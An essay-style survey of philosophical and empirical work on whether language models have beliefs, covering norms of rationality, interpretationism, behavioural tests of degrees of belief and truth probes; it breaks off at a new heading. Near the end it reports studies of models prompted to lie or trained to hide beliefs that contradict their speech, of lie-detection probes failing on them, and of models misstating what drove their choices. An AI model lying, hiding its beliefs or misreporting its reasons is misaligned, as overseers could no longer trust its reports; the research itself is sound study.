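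For questions about capital cities, the evidence model is clearly the sensible one, since raters' preferences don't determine which city is Australia's capital. For tone or politeness, their preferences may simply be the standard. But a rater who compares two answers gives a single verdict on both accuracy and tone, and the optimiser cannot separate them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as a proxy that developers use because they cannot write down precisely what they want. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one, or like answers that agree with them, training will also reward plausible or agreeable answers. A state could then help to please the raters while representing the world falsely. This would be the same problem as in the case of the medical books, but with raters in place of the old doctors.

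Developers can rely less on raters' opinions in mathematics and programming. A program compares the model's final answer with a known result, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A wrong answer gets no reward, even if it would impress a rater. These checks track truth more closely than ratings do, but imperfectly, since faulty reasoning can reach the right result and bad code can pass weak tests. They also cover only some subjects. A model's states about prime numbers might be supposed to be true, while its states about history or medicine might only be supposed to suit the raters. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a given model is subject to norms of rationality, but on their account of function the answer could differ by topic.

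### Cameras

Hofweber and colleagues also consider connecting a model to the world through perception. Images from a camera can change the model's internal states, much as what people see changes what they believe. Since perception generally has the function of showing how things are, states that respond to it properly could have the function of being true. Their point goes beyond the usual "grounding" problem of whether a model's words and states refer to anything in the world.

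Giving a model a camera doesn't settle whether its states are supposed to be true, because that also depends on how developers train it to use the images. Suppose they train it to predict the captions that people wrote for photographs. If people often write "wolf" under pictures of huskies, a model that represents the huskies as wolves will predict the captions better, and the training will not correct it. Now suppose that training rewards a robot only when it picks up a cup. If the robot represents the cup as on the left when it is on the right, it will miss, whatever anyone has written about the cup. With this kind of training, there is a much stronger case that states about the positions of objects are supposed to be true.

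Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the objection that even the robot has access only to its camera images. But human sight is limited in the same way, and nobody normally concludes that people have beliefs only about how things look.

### Text selected for being true

Developers could also try to build in the aim from the start by pre-training a model only on text they have selected for being true. Hofweber and colleagues insist that the text's truth has to be part of the model's purpose, so text that is largely true by accident would not be enough.

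On this account, whether a model's states are beliefs can depend on why its developer chose the training data. Suppose two companies train identical models on the same encyclopedia in the same order and end up with the same parameters. One company chose the encyclopedia because its articles are accurate. The other wanted to test some new chips and chose it because it was free. The states of the first company's model could be beliefs while the same states in the other model were not, even though no experiment on the outputs or activations could tell the two models apart. Anyone who attributes beliefs to explain or predict behaviour will find this hard to accept.

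A defender can reply that function often depends on history. A stone that someone has shaped as a paperweight has a function that a stone of the same shape on a beach lacks. This is a fair point about the model as a product, but nobody at either company had any intentions about the particular pattern of activations that represents Paris, since the optimiser produced it. If the pattern has a function, it seems more likely to come from why the optimiser kept it, much as the heart's function comes from what hearts did for earlier animals. In both models, the optimiser kept the pattern because it made the next word of the encyclopedia easier to predict.

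Post-training does better on this test, because a reward for correct answers changes which patterns the optimiser keeps. A designer's purpose can therefore make a difference to the model's states when it affects the training, but it is doubtful that it can when it only explains why somebody picked the data. Companies also have several purposes, and may want a model to be popular as well as accurate. Hofweber and colleagues themselves say it is unclear exactly what a state needs in order to have truth as its standard.

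### From truth to consistency

Hofweber and colleagues argue that if a model's beliefs are supposed to be true, they are also supposed to be logically consistent, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. They argue separately that norms of probability apply too. They think a pre-trained model does not have to be consistent. People on the internet contradict one another, so a model that learned its training text faithfully would learn the contradictions as well. People also receive conflicting evidence, but about a world that contains no contradictions.

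A language model's contradictions are hard to interpret when it has been through both pre-training and post-training. If it gives two incompatible dates for the same battle, it may be violating a norm of rationality, or it may be doing what pre-training required. Hofweber and colleagues think researchers could distinguish these explanations by controlling how consistent the pre-training text is. Researchers cannot do this with current models, which learned from huge collections of text that nobody had checked for consistency.

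### The case that no model qualifies

The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman, of Bentley University, argues more broadly that language models, given their structure, cannot have attitudes like beliefs or intentions if either of two views about norms of belief is right. Philosophers who hold the first view, whom she calls mere constitutivists, allow that there may be a norm of belief, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Normativists hold that belief is subject to a norm in some stronger sense. She distinguishes both groups from philosophers who deny that there are norms of belief in any sense.

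This is hard to reconcile with Hofweber and colleagues' view, because post-training changes a model's parameters but normally not its architecture. If they are right that the truth norm comes from training, a pre-trained model and its post-trained successor can share the same structure even though the norm applies to only one of them. To show that neither has beliefs, an argument from structure would have to show either that no training could give such a system's states the function of being true, or that belief requires more than this function.

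*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that what models lack is responsibility for their outputs. Negative feedback in training adjusts a model's parameters, but the paper describes this as mechanical optimisation, unlike a person reflecting on a mistake and rejecting it. A model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has also made no commitment that it is prepared to defend or that anyone could hold it responsible for. This is a serious objection if belief binds the believer to the truth, since it is hard to see how an obligation could bind something that cannot take responsibility. The objection has much less force if the norm belongs only to the concept of belief. An arrow can miss its target without being responsible for where it lands, and natural selection gave our ancestors' states their functions without anyone reflecting on them.

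The conclusion about mere constitutivism is therefore the harder of the two to defend. People who deny that norms are part of what belief is, such as Papineau and Schnurr, can accept everything Hernandez Flowerman argues and still think that a model has beliefs.

### Norms that do not depend on an observer

Kim does not explain what makes a norm of rationality apply to a state. Hofweber and colleagues propose that the norm applies because the state has the function of being true. If this function comes from training, the state would have it even if nobody ever interpreted the model's output, just as an irregular heartbeat was a fault before there were doctors.

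But a truth norm is not sufficient for belief. An almanac's publisher selects its entries for being true, and an almanac that gives the wrong time for a sunset fails at its purpose, yet an almanac has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues can answer that a model, unlike an almanac, has internal states that represent the world and lead to its behavior, but they only assume this for the sake of argument.

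Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) suggest in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably do so in a purely associative, arational way, a possibility that makes the assumption less safe. They are replying to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who appeal to rationality to argue that language models do not think. An associative model might go from "France" to "Paris" as a person goes from "salt" to "pepper", without taking anything to be the case. By Kim's requirement, it would have thoughts but no beliefs. Rewarding it for correct answers might only strengthen the associations that happen to produce them, so that it answers reliably but still doesn't take Paris to be the capital.

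## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Some philosophers hold that anything that behaves in every way as a believer would has the belief. In their view, to believe that Paris is the capital of France is to show a certain pattern in what one does or would do. It makes no difference whether a model gets from "France" to "Paris" by association or by some other route. On this view, the two companies' identical models, trained on the same encyclopedia, would have the same beliefs because they would behave alike, whatever anyone at either company intended.

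### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way of predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. We assume that the thing is rational and work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to observe, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. Then we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. Someone playing chess against a computer takes this stance when she attacks its queen and expects it to move the queen to safety, and she needn't know anything about the program. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's 1981 claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

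This is a form of interpretationism. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* starts from a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who applied the view to ChatGPT in 2025. On their definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The definition leaves open how accurate the predictions must be, but it can't require perfection, since people are not perfectly rational either.

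The hypothesis has to cover beliefs and desires together. Suppose a chatbot writes that Lyon is the capital of France. It might believe this and want to inform the user, or it might believe that Paris is the capital and want to write a story. Further behaviour can separate the two hypotheses. If the chatbot directs the same user to Paris when she needs her country's embassy, that favours the second. *AI Wellbeing* gives the example of an artificial agent that prepares a Valentine's Day party. The agent's many conversations during the day have little in common except that they help to bring the party about, so an observer who works out this goal can make sense of all of them together.

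For interpretationists, Kim's requirement holds almost by definition, because every attribution of a belief includes the hypothesis that the system is rational. The definition also includes minimal rationality. If a model contradicted itself so often on some topics that assuming it was rational didn't help predict its answers, an interpretationist would say that it had no beliefs on those topics, rather than call it an irrational believer. A model that contradicts itself now and then can still have beliefs and be irrational, because the assumption may work well enough overall.

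Interpretationists use norms of rationality only to make predictions, so unlike Hofweber and colleagues, they don't have to show that a model's states are supposed to be true. A model trained only on old medical books may believe in the four humours if it explains fevers and recommends treatments as a believer would.

The view also requires little of a believer in other respects. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss models' use of new names for new things, which is hard to explain if models only pass on what people have already written. It would be easy to explain if the models had beliefs and intentions, and an interpretationist may say that they do. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, very simple creatures could have such attitudes too, without being conscious or intelligent.

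### Schwitzgebel's dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, agrees that belief lies on the surface, but he counts more than behaviour as surface. His example is a woman who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Her behavioural dispositions include saying so when asked and refusing to wear them. She also has cognitive dispositions, which are tendencies to move into further mental states, such as thinking less of a friend's taste when the friend wears a pair. Her phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the sight of them. According to Schwitzgebel, to have the belief is to have this pattern of dispositions robustly, across a wide variety of situations. The dispositions hold only when nothing interferes, so she might still keep quiet to spare a friend's feelings,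 or wear the dungarees to put off a suitor.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, so a creature with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted. To show that belief works the same way, he imagines an alien whose internal organisation is as unlike ours as possible. It recoils from a picture of plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say it finds them hideous. He adds that we care what our friends believe because we care what they will do, feel and conclude. If two friends were alike in all these respects but had different internal workings, we would want a word for what they had in common, and would end up using it instead of "belief".

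People often have only part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel treats these as in-between cases, where it is not quite right to say either that the person believes the proposition or that she doesn't. He thinks conscious experience is too central to our interest in belief to leave out, so a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between believer, even if its behaviour were perfect. On his view, whether a language model fully believes anything depends on whether it is conscious, and he expects researchers to disagree about that for a long time.

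In the meantime he proposes the term "belief*" for a state with the right behavioural dispositions, and the cognitive dispositions that we can define through them, but with no commitment about experience. (Chalmers's "quasi-belief" serves a similar purpose.) A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently says so when someone asks.
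- It often says so, or something consistent with it, when the fact bears on another question.
- It rarely denies the fact or its obvious consequences, and rarely professes ignorance.
- It commonly draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing.
- All this stays fairly stable unless someone presents evidence against the fact.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese, answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. But he thought that models were already very stable about Paris, and that this was probably enough for belief*. His examples are weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable, but the conditions are still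 a useful test.

These conditions are very close to the reading of Kim's requirement that excluded the almanac, which never corrects its own contradictions, and a model with beliefs* would meet the requirement on that reading. But Schwitzgebel describes only what believers tend to do, and an extravert who stays at home on Saturday breaks no rule. Someone who agrees with Schwitzgebel can therefore say that models have beliefs* without first deciding whether norms of rationality bind them, although she can hardly check the conditions without asking which conclusions follow from which claims.

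Whether a text-only model can have beliefs also depends on which behaviour counts. If belief requires dispositions to move about in the world, a robot could have beliefs but a text-only model could not. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that returns to the drawer where it left a patient's pills, after someone has secretly moved them. It would be natural to say the robot thinks the pills are still there, because this explains where it looks. A chatbot has fewer ways to show what it takes to be true, but researchers can still compare what it says about a matter with what it decides.

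### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the machine learning researcher Bryan Wilder asked whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, would let an observer predict the model's other answers about that case. If it does, they interpret the number as the model's degree of belief.

They used three domains with 500 cases each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a partial transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads what participants in a social science experiment saw in each of two conditions, and the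 unknown is which condition led to the higher average outcome.

For every case, Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions to each of nine models, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Three of the questions ask how likely the event is: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision. One of these simply asks whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 state a rule or some stakes. For example:

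- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10 per cent.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen if missing a case is nine times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

Someone who wants the best result on average should treat these three alike. If the probability of disease is p, the bet's average gain is 9p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.1. The same calculation applies to the costs. Smolin and Wilder also wrote equivalent questions for thresholds of 5, 20 and 33.3 per cent. Because the prompts specify the stakes, an observer can infer the model's beliefs without first guessing its preferences.

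Their statistical model gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, it assumes

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(z / (1 − z)). In plain words, each question has a threshold, at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and a steepness β, which determines how sharply the answers change around it. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. With a steepness of 3, a model whose z is 0.1 says yes about 8 per cent of the time, and one whose z is 0.3 does so about 83 per cent of the time. With a steepness of 0.5, the figures are 40 and 57 per cent, so the number hardly guides the decision.

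Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some restriction like this, the exercise would show nothing, because a number with enough digits can encode any set of answers. If each digit recorded the answer to one question, a single number would "explain" even a model that answered at random. Davidson's traveller had the same problem with her translations. In an essay on whether models have beliefs, Wilder argues that any behaviour makes sense given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, so he sees no way to avoid measuring a system against the beliefs a rational agent ought to form. He reaches much the same conclusion as Kim, but from the need to make the statistics informative.

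The researchers fitted the thresholds and other settings to one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The highly capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number for each case, or allowing more flexible curves, barely changed the predictions.

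Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases where they could parse all 16 answers. This excluded few cases for most models but 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so the comparison between weak and strong models is less reliable for Werewolf.

### New questions and new domains

So far, the observer had seen how each model responded to each kind of question. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted their statistical model to two of the three ways of stating the stakes and predicted answers to the third, for example predicting bets from thresholds and costs. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the third, and then combined both changes. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, accounting for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, but were considerably less accurate for the weaker ones. This is better evidence of something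 like belief than the first result. An observer who had only learned that certain answers tend to go together in kidney cases would have no basis for predicting a bet about a werewolf. They would have one if they assumed that the model has a degree of belief and follows the stated payoffs.

They also checked whether z left out any information the models used. Suppose a model's decision to screen a patient still helped to predict whether the patient had kidney disease after the observer took z into account. The model would then be using information missing from its supposed belief. For highly capable models, this leftover connection was small, averaging below 5 per cent on the researchers' scale.

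Inferring z from many answers is laborious, so Smolin and Wilder tested how well a single stated probability could replace them. They measured predictive performance as concordance above 0.5, the level that guessing would achieve. For the best models, the stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the performance of all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, it would recover 0.37 / 0.40, or about 92 per cent. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

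A stated probability can carry the right information without exactly matching the model's decisions. The weaker models showed framing effects, meaning their thresholds depended on how the question described the stakes. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule about probability. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether this is irrational, since a cautious person might also demand better odds before betting. They suggest that even these models have degrees of belief, because their answers in each framing still rise and fall with the same hidden number. They also suggest that the models may not hold these degrees of belief as probabilities. The framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest model.

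Finally, they examined how reasoning affects the probability a model gives. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each domain. Each model wrote five passages of reasoning about a case, without having to commit to a figure. The researchers then continued each passage five times with a request for a probability, which produced 750 answers per model in each domain. Typically, about half the variation among the answers to a case came from which passage they followed. In another version, the researchers used 20 passages per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers generally predicted each other better when they followed the same passage, but answers that followed different passages still had some predictive value.

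Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish the beliefs of a model from those of an instance (the model together with a particular text). A doctor may likewise change her estimate as she thinks a case over. But the passages about a patient all drew on the same profile, so the answers that followed them differed because of chance in the sampling, not because the evidence differed. How serious this is depends on how far apart the answers were, which we can't learn from a share of the variation. If a model's estimates ran only from 18 to 22 per cent, few people would call it unreasonable.

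### From prediction to belief

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They claim only that attributing beliefs is useful for predicting what capable models do. In decision theory, this may be all that "belief" means. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman makes fun of the resulting confusion. Her speaker, who studies medical decisions by language models, uses "beliefs" for a probability distribution. The audience objects, and the speaker retreats to "risk representations" and eventually to "pseudo-probability vectors". Hullman notes in a comment below the piece that nobody objects to talk of beliefs when the subject is an idealised rational agent. But the sceptic asks whether a model's probability is a belief in the same sense as a patient's belief that she is ill.

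One reason for doubt is that much simpler systems would pass part of the test. A hospital could write a program that uses a short formula to calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and blood pressure, then compares the risk with a threshold the user chooses. The calculated risk would predict all the program's decisions, more accurately than any single number predicts a language model's, yet hardly anyone would say that the program believes the patient is ill. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave a more extreme example, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse like an intelligent person, but only by looking up its replies.

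An interpretationist can answer that what matters is whether we can predict a system as an agent that forms the beliefs it should and acts on them. As Wilder says, a system can be perfectly predictable and have no beliefs. The hospital's program fits the interpretationist's description only for one question. It can't use its estimate to answer a worried relative or read a Werewolf transcript, whereas the same language models did well in three very different domains. We also gain nothing by attributing beliefs to the program, because its formula is short and already predicts everything it does. But nobody can predict a language model's next paragraph by working through billions of parameters by hand. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post in memory of Dennett, argues on similar grounds that the intentional stance is the best tool we have for explaining what these models do.

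This second answer seems to make belief depend on our ignorance, because a model would stop having beliefs once somebody could follow every step of its computation. Dennett considered the same problem for people. He imagined Martians who could predict everything humans do from physics alone, and argued that they would still miss something real if they didn't see the patterns we describe as beliefs and desires. For example, many different physical events could count as buying the same shares, and only someone who sees what the buyer wants can tell what those events have in common. If he is right, the pattern in a language model's answers would also be real, even if nobody needed it to make predictions.

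Block's machine is harder to deal with. It could not exist, because it would have to store too many conversations, but interpretationism is a claim about what belief is, so it has to hold for imaginary cases too. The consistent reply is to accept that the machine would have beliefs. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that on purely behavioural views even a thing made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs, if it would always act and react as a believer does. On his own view, he can say that the balsa wood would have beliefs* but, without any experiences, would at most be an in-between believer. People who find it incredible that Block's machine would have beliefs usually conclude that belief depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein investigate both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether ChatGPT has a mind.

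The experiment also tests less than the interpretationist's definition requires. Every question concerned one uncertain event with two possible outcomes, and every decision stood alone. Smolin and Wilder say that testing other kinds of task is important future work. Their results show how well a degree of belief predicts decisions about the same event, but not whether it has the right effects on other beliefs. For example, a model that thinks a patient probably has kidney disease should also expect certain blood test results, and should change its estimate if the results come back normal. Kim thought these evidential relations give a belief its content, and Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* include them too.

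The prompts may also have made coherence easier to achieve, because they instructed the models to give their reasoning before answering. A model told to screen if the probability is at least 10 per cent can write down an estimate, compare it with 10 per cent and answer accordingly. Much of the agreement between its stated probability and its decisions might then come from its ability to follow instructions and do arithmetic. But it would still need to arrive at similar estimates in separate prompts, and the stronger models evidently did. For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that those models have degrees of belief about the cases they were shown. Someone who thinks belief requires more than behaviour will regard it as one condition that the models have met.

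### Choices and stated reasons

A model's stated probabilities can agree with its decisions even if the model is wrong about what led to those decisions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models could name the factor that mattered most to a choice. In some problems, the models chose which of two imaginary drugs would give patients the best outcome over five years. Each drug had a low, medium or high level of efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each was better than the other on at least one of these attributes. Other problems involved public policies or software. After choosing, the model named the single most important attribute.

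Freedman and Toni tested four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with more and with less reasoning. For each theme, they used 400 problems to fit a regression and another 100 to test it. They presented every problem in four versions, which varied the order of the options and attributes, and sampled three answers to each version. The regression gives each attribute a weight and multiplies it by the difference between the two options on that attribute. For example, if efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.5, a drug that is one level better on efficacy gains 1.2 points, and a competing drug that is two levels better on safety gains 1.0. The regression therefore identifies efficacy as the driver of the choice.

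The regression predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on new problems. But the attribute a model named matched the one the regression identified as driving the choice only 61.0 per cent of the time. When the researchers used a separate prompt to ask the models to score how decisive each attribute was, the match rate was almost the same, at 61.3 per cent. Picking one of the four attributes at random would produce a match 25 per cent of the time, though a model could do better than that just by naming an attribute that favours the option it chose.

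The models weren't naming attributes arbitrarily. When Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3 per cent of cases. Some of the mismatches were also close calls, in which two attributes contributed almost equally. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two, the named attribute differed from the driver 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent in the quarter with the largest gap. (For this comparison the researchers worked out the driver from the option that the model had actually chosen.)

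To test whether the regression or the model's stated reason was the better guide when the two disagreed, they removed one attribute from the prompt in 314 such cases. Removing the attribute that the regression had identified as the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of them, while removing the one that the model had named changed it in 36.0 per cent. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options gave similar figures, 59.6 and 30.6 per cent. So the regression often correctly identified what influenced a choice when the model did not, although the attributes that the models named also had some influence.

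Freedman and Toni call this a weak form of "superficial belief" that applies only to decisions of this kind, and they acknowledge that their problems are artificial. Because the prompt had already set the goal of a good outcome after five years, the weight on efficacy can reflect how much the model takes efficacy to contribute to that goal, even though giving efficacy a high weight sounds more like a preference than a belief.

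Their result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a capable model's stated probability is a good summary of its belief, since a person may know how likely she thinks rain is and still be wrong about why she took her umbrella. The mismatch casts doubt on a more specific belief, such as the belief that safety matters most in choosing a drug. If a model says this but regularly chooses the more effective drug over the safer one, an interpretationist will attribute whatever belief best predicts the model's behaviour as a whole, including what it says. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model is an in-between case because it is disposed to speak as a believer would but not to choose as one.

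## Belief as an internal representation

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske held that a belief is a state inside the believer, a view called representationalism. For a system to believe that Paris is the capital of France, it must have an inner state that represents Paris as the capital and helps guide what the system does. On this view, the answer "Paris" is at most evidence that the system has this belief.

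Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation, but they have a practical reason for looking inside models. Economists can find out how likely a person thinks rain is by paying her more for better forecasts. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it, though Smolin and Wilder got useful results from behaviour by writing the stakes into the prompt. However, researchers can change any of a model's activations and run it again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns them a degree of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes.

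### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers start with statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at its last word, usually in a late layer, because by then the activations can carry information about the whole sentence. The probe receives these numbers but not the sentence. A simple probe computes

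p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An optimiser adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights pick out a "truth direction", and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the higher the probe's reading.

A probe might do well on one subject by picking up something specific to that subject, so researchers also test it on others. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early truth probe in 2023 using statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained their probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this test on Meta's LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes were right 69 to 88 per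 cent of the time, depending on the subject and the layer.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is more belief-like the better it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right on questions to which the model should know the answers. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it succeeds, and true beliefs explain this better than false ones. Suppose developers train a model on the encyclopedia of an invented world, with its own capitals and chemistry. An internal state that tracked which sentences were true according to that encyclopedia could be coherent, work the same way for every subject and determine the model's answers, but it would not be accurate. One could object that this model has false beliefs, as a child raised by liars would.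 Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, which would let this model pass. They decided that reasonableness is too hard to test, but allow that it may suit models trained on specially chosen data. Accuracy is therefore better understood as a guide to finding beliefs in ordinary models than as part of what belief is.

Accuracy can't identify beliefs by itself. Researchers can only measure it on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists.

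Coherence requires the readings to be roughly consistent and to extend to logical combinations of sentences. The probe should give the same reading to sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the readings for "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" should sum to 1, even though nobody knows which is true. A state could accurately mark simple positive statements on every subject as true or false, and drive the model's answers to them, but still fail on coherence because adding "not" to a statement didn't change the reading.

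In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes of LLaMA on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on positive statements were correct on about 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts but only 37 to 41 per cent of their negations. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18 per cent, so the word had some effect, but far too little. Adding the positive versions of the test statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements. They had not found a general representation of truth in LLaMA, but one may still exist.

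The standard of uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. In a hypothetical model, a high value of some activation could mark truths about cities while a low value marks truths about plants. The representation could be accurate and coherent on both subjects, and the model could use it for both, but a probe trained on cities would label true statements about plants as false and false ones as true. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found a milder version of this problem. The truth direction for positive statements about cities seemed to differ from the one for negated statements.

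Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model without a uniform representation might still have beliefs in some sense. They want uniformity because a probe is most useful on subjects where we don't already know what the model believes. That explains why uniformity is useful to us, but not why belief would require it. If a woman's brain stored geography and botany in different ways, nobody would conclude that she had beliefs about only one of them.

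Finally, the model has to use the representation as it would use a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein use a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello to show how a probe could mislead us about this. A probe that had learned the rules could reconstruct the board position from traces of earlier moves, even if the model never computed that position. Similarly, a powerful truth probe might recover the words "Paris" and "France" from the activations and supply the geographical knowledge itself. Its readings could be accurate, coherent and uniform without corresponding to anything the model used.

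Researchers can check whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false, and tested whether its answers changed when they shifted the activations from the "true" side to the "false" side. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity made it choose the newspaper, that would be stronger evidence of use than a changed verdict on the sentence, because beliefs are supposed to affect choices. But it is hard to say in general how a belief should change behaviour, because true beliefs are as useful for lying as for giving honest advice.

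### Coherence in Kim and in the four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a condition a representation must meet to count as a belief, rather than as a norm for beliefs. Their condition resembles Kim's minimal rationality, and they compare it to what Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis demanded of believers. But Kim also required that beliefs be open to evaluation by norms of rationality, and none of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards requires this. The standards describe what a representation does and how useful it is to us, so a state could meet all of them even if it wasn't supposed to be true or consistent.

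Whether coherence is a condition for belief affects what a failed coherence test can show. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. The model may have incoherent credences, the probe may be measuring something other than belief, or the probe may be inaccurate. If coherence is a condition for belief, a large enough failure favours the last two explanations. Researchers who accept the condition could therefore find that a model's beliefs are somewhat irrational, but never that they are severely irrational.

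### Newer probes and harder tests

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the conclusion Levinstein and Herrmann drew from negation. It hypothesises that a probe's success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. To check this, the researchers trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones, in models ranging from Llama 2 7B to the more capable Llama 3.1 70B. They counted any performance better than chance as successful generalisation, which is a low bar.

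*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes other results from 2025, in which truth directions carried over well to simple logical transformations of statements but less well to more complex sets of questions. Adding a premise before a statement could also shift the probe's reading. This would be a fault if the premise were irrelevant, but a believer should change her mind if the premise is good evidence.

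Lie detection is a harder test for probes, because the model's output differs from its supposed belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona prompt. When the prompts differ, a probe may succeed just by telling the prompts apart. The researchers call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other properties, to address much the same problem that Levinstein and Herrmann identified.

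Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, including two probes, on two kinds of lie. The first kind were lies that models told because of their prompts, collected from 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on these lies when the models were more capable. The second kind came from 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Cooney verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and showed that they carried over to new tasks. Both probes did much worse on these models, possibly because they had learned to recognise the circumstances of a prompted lie instead of a conflict between belief and speech. Only a detector that read the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent, partly because Cooney had verified the beliefs from the same kind of reasoning. He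 concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

### Graded belief stability

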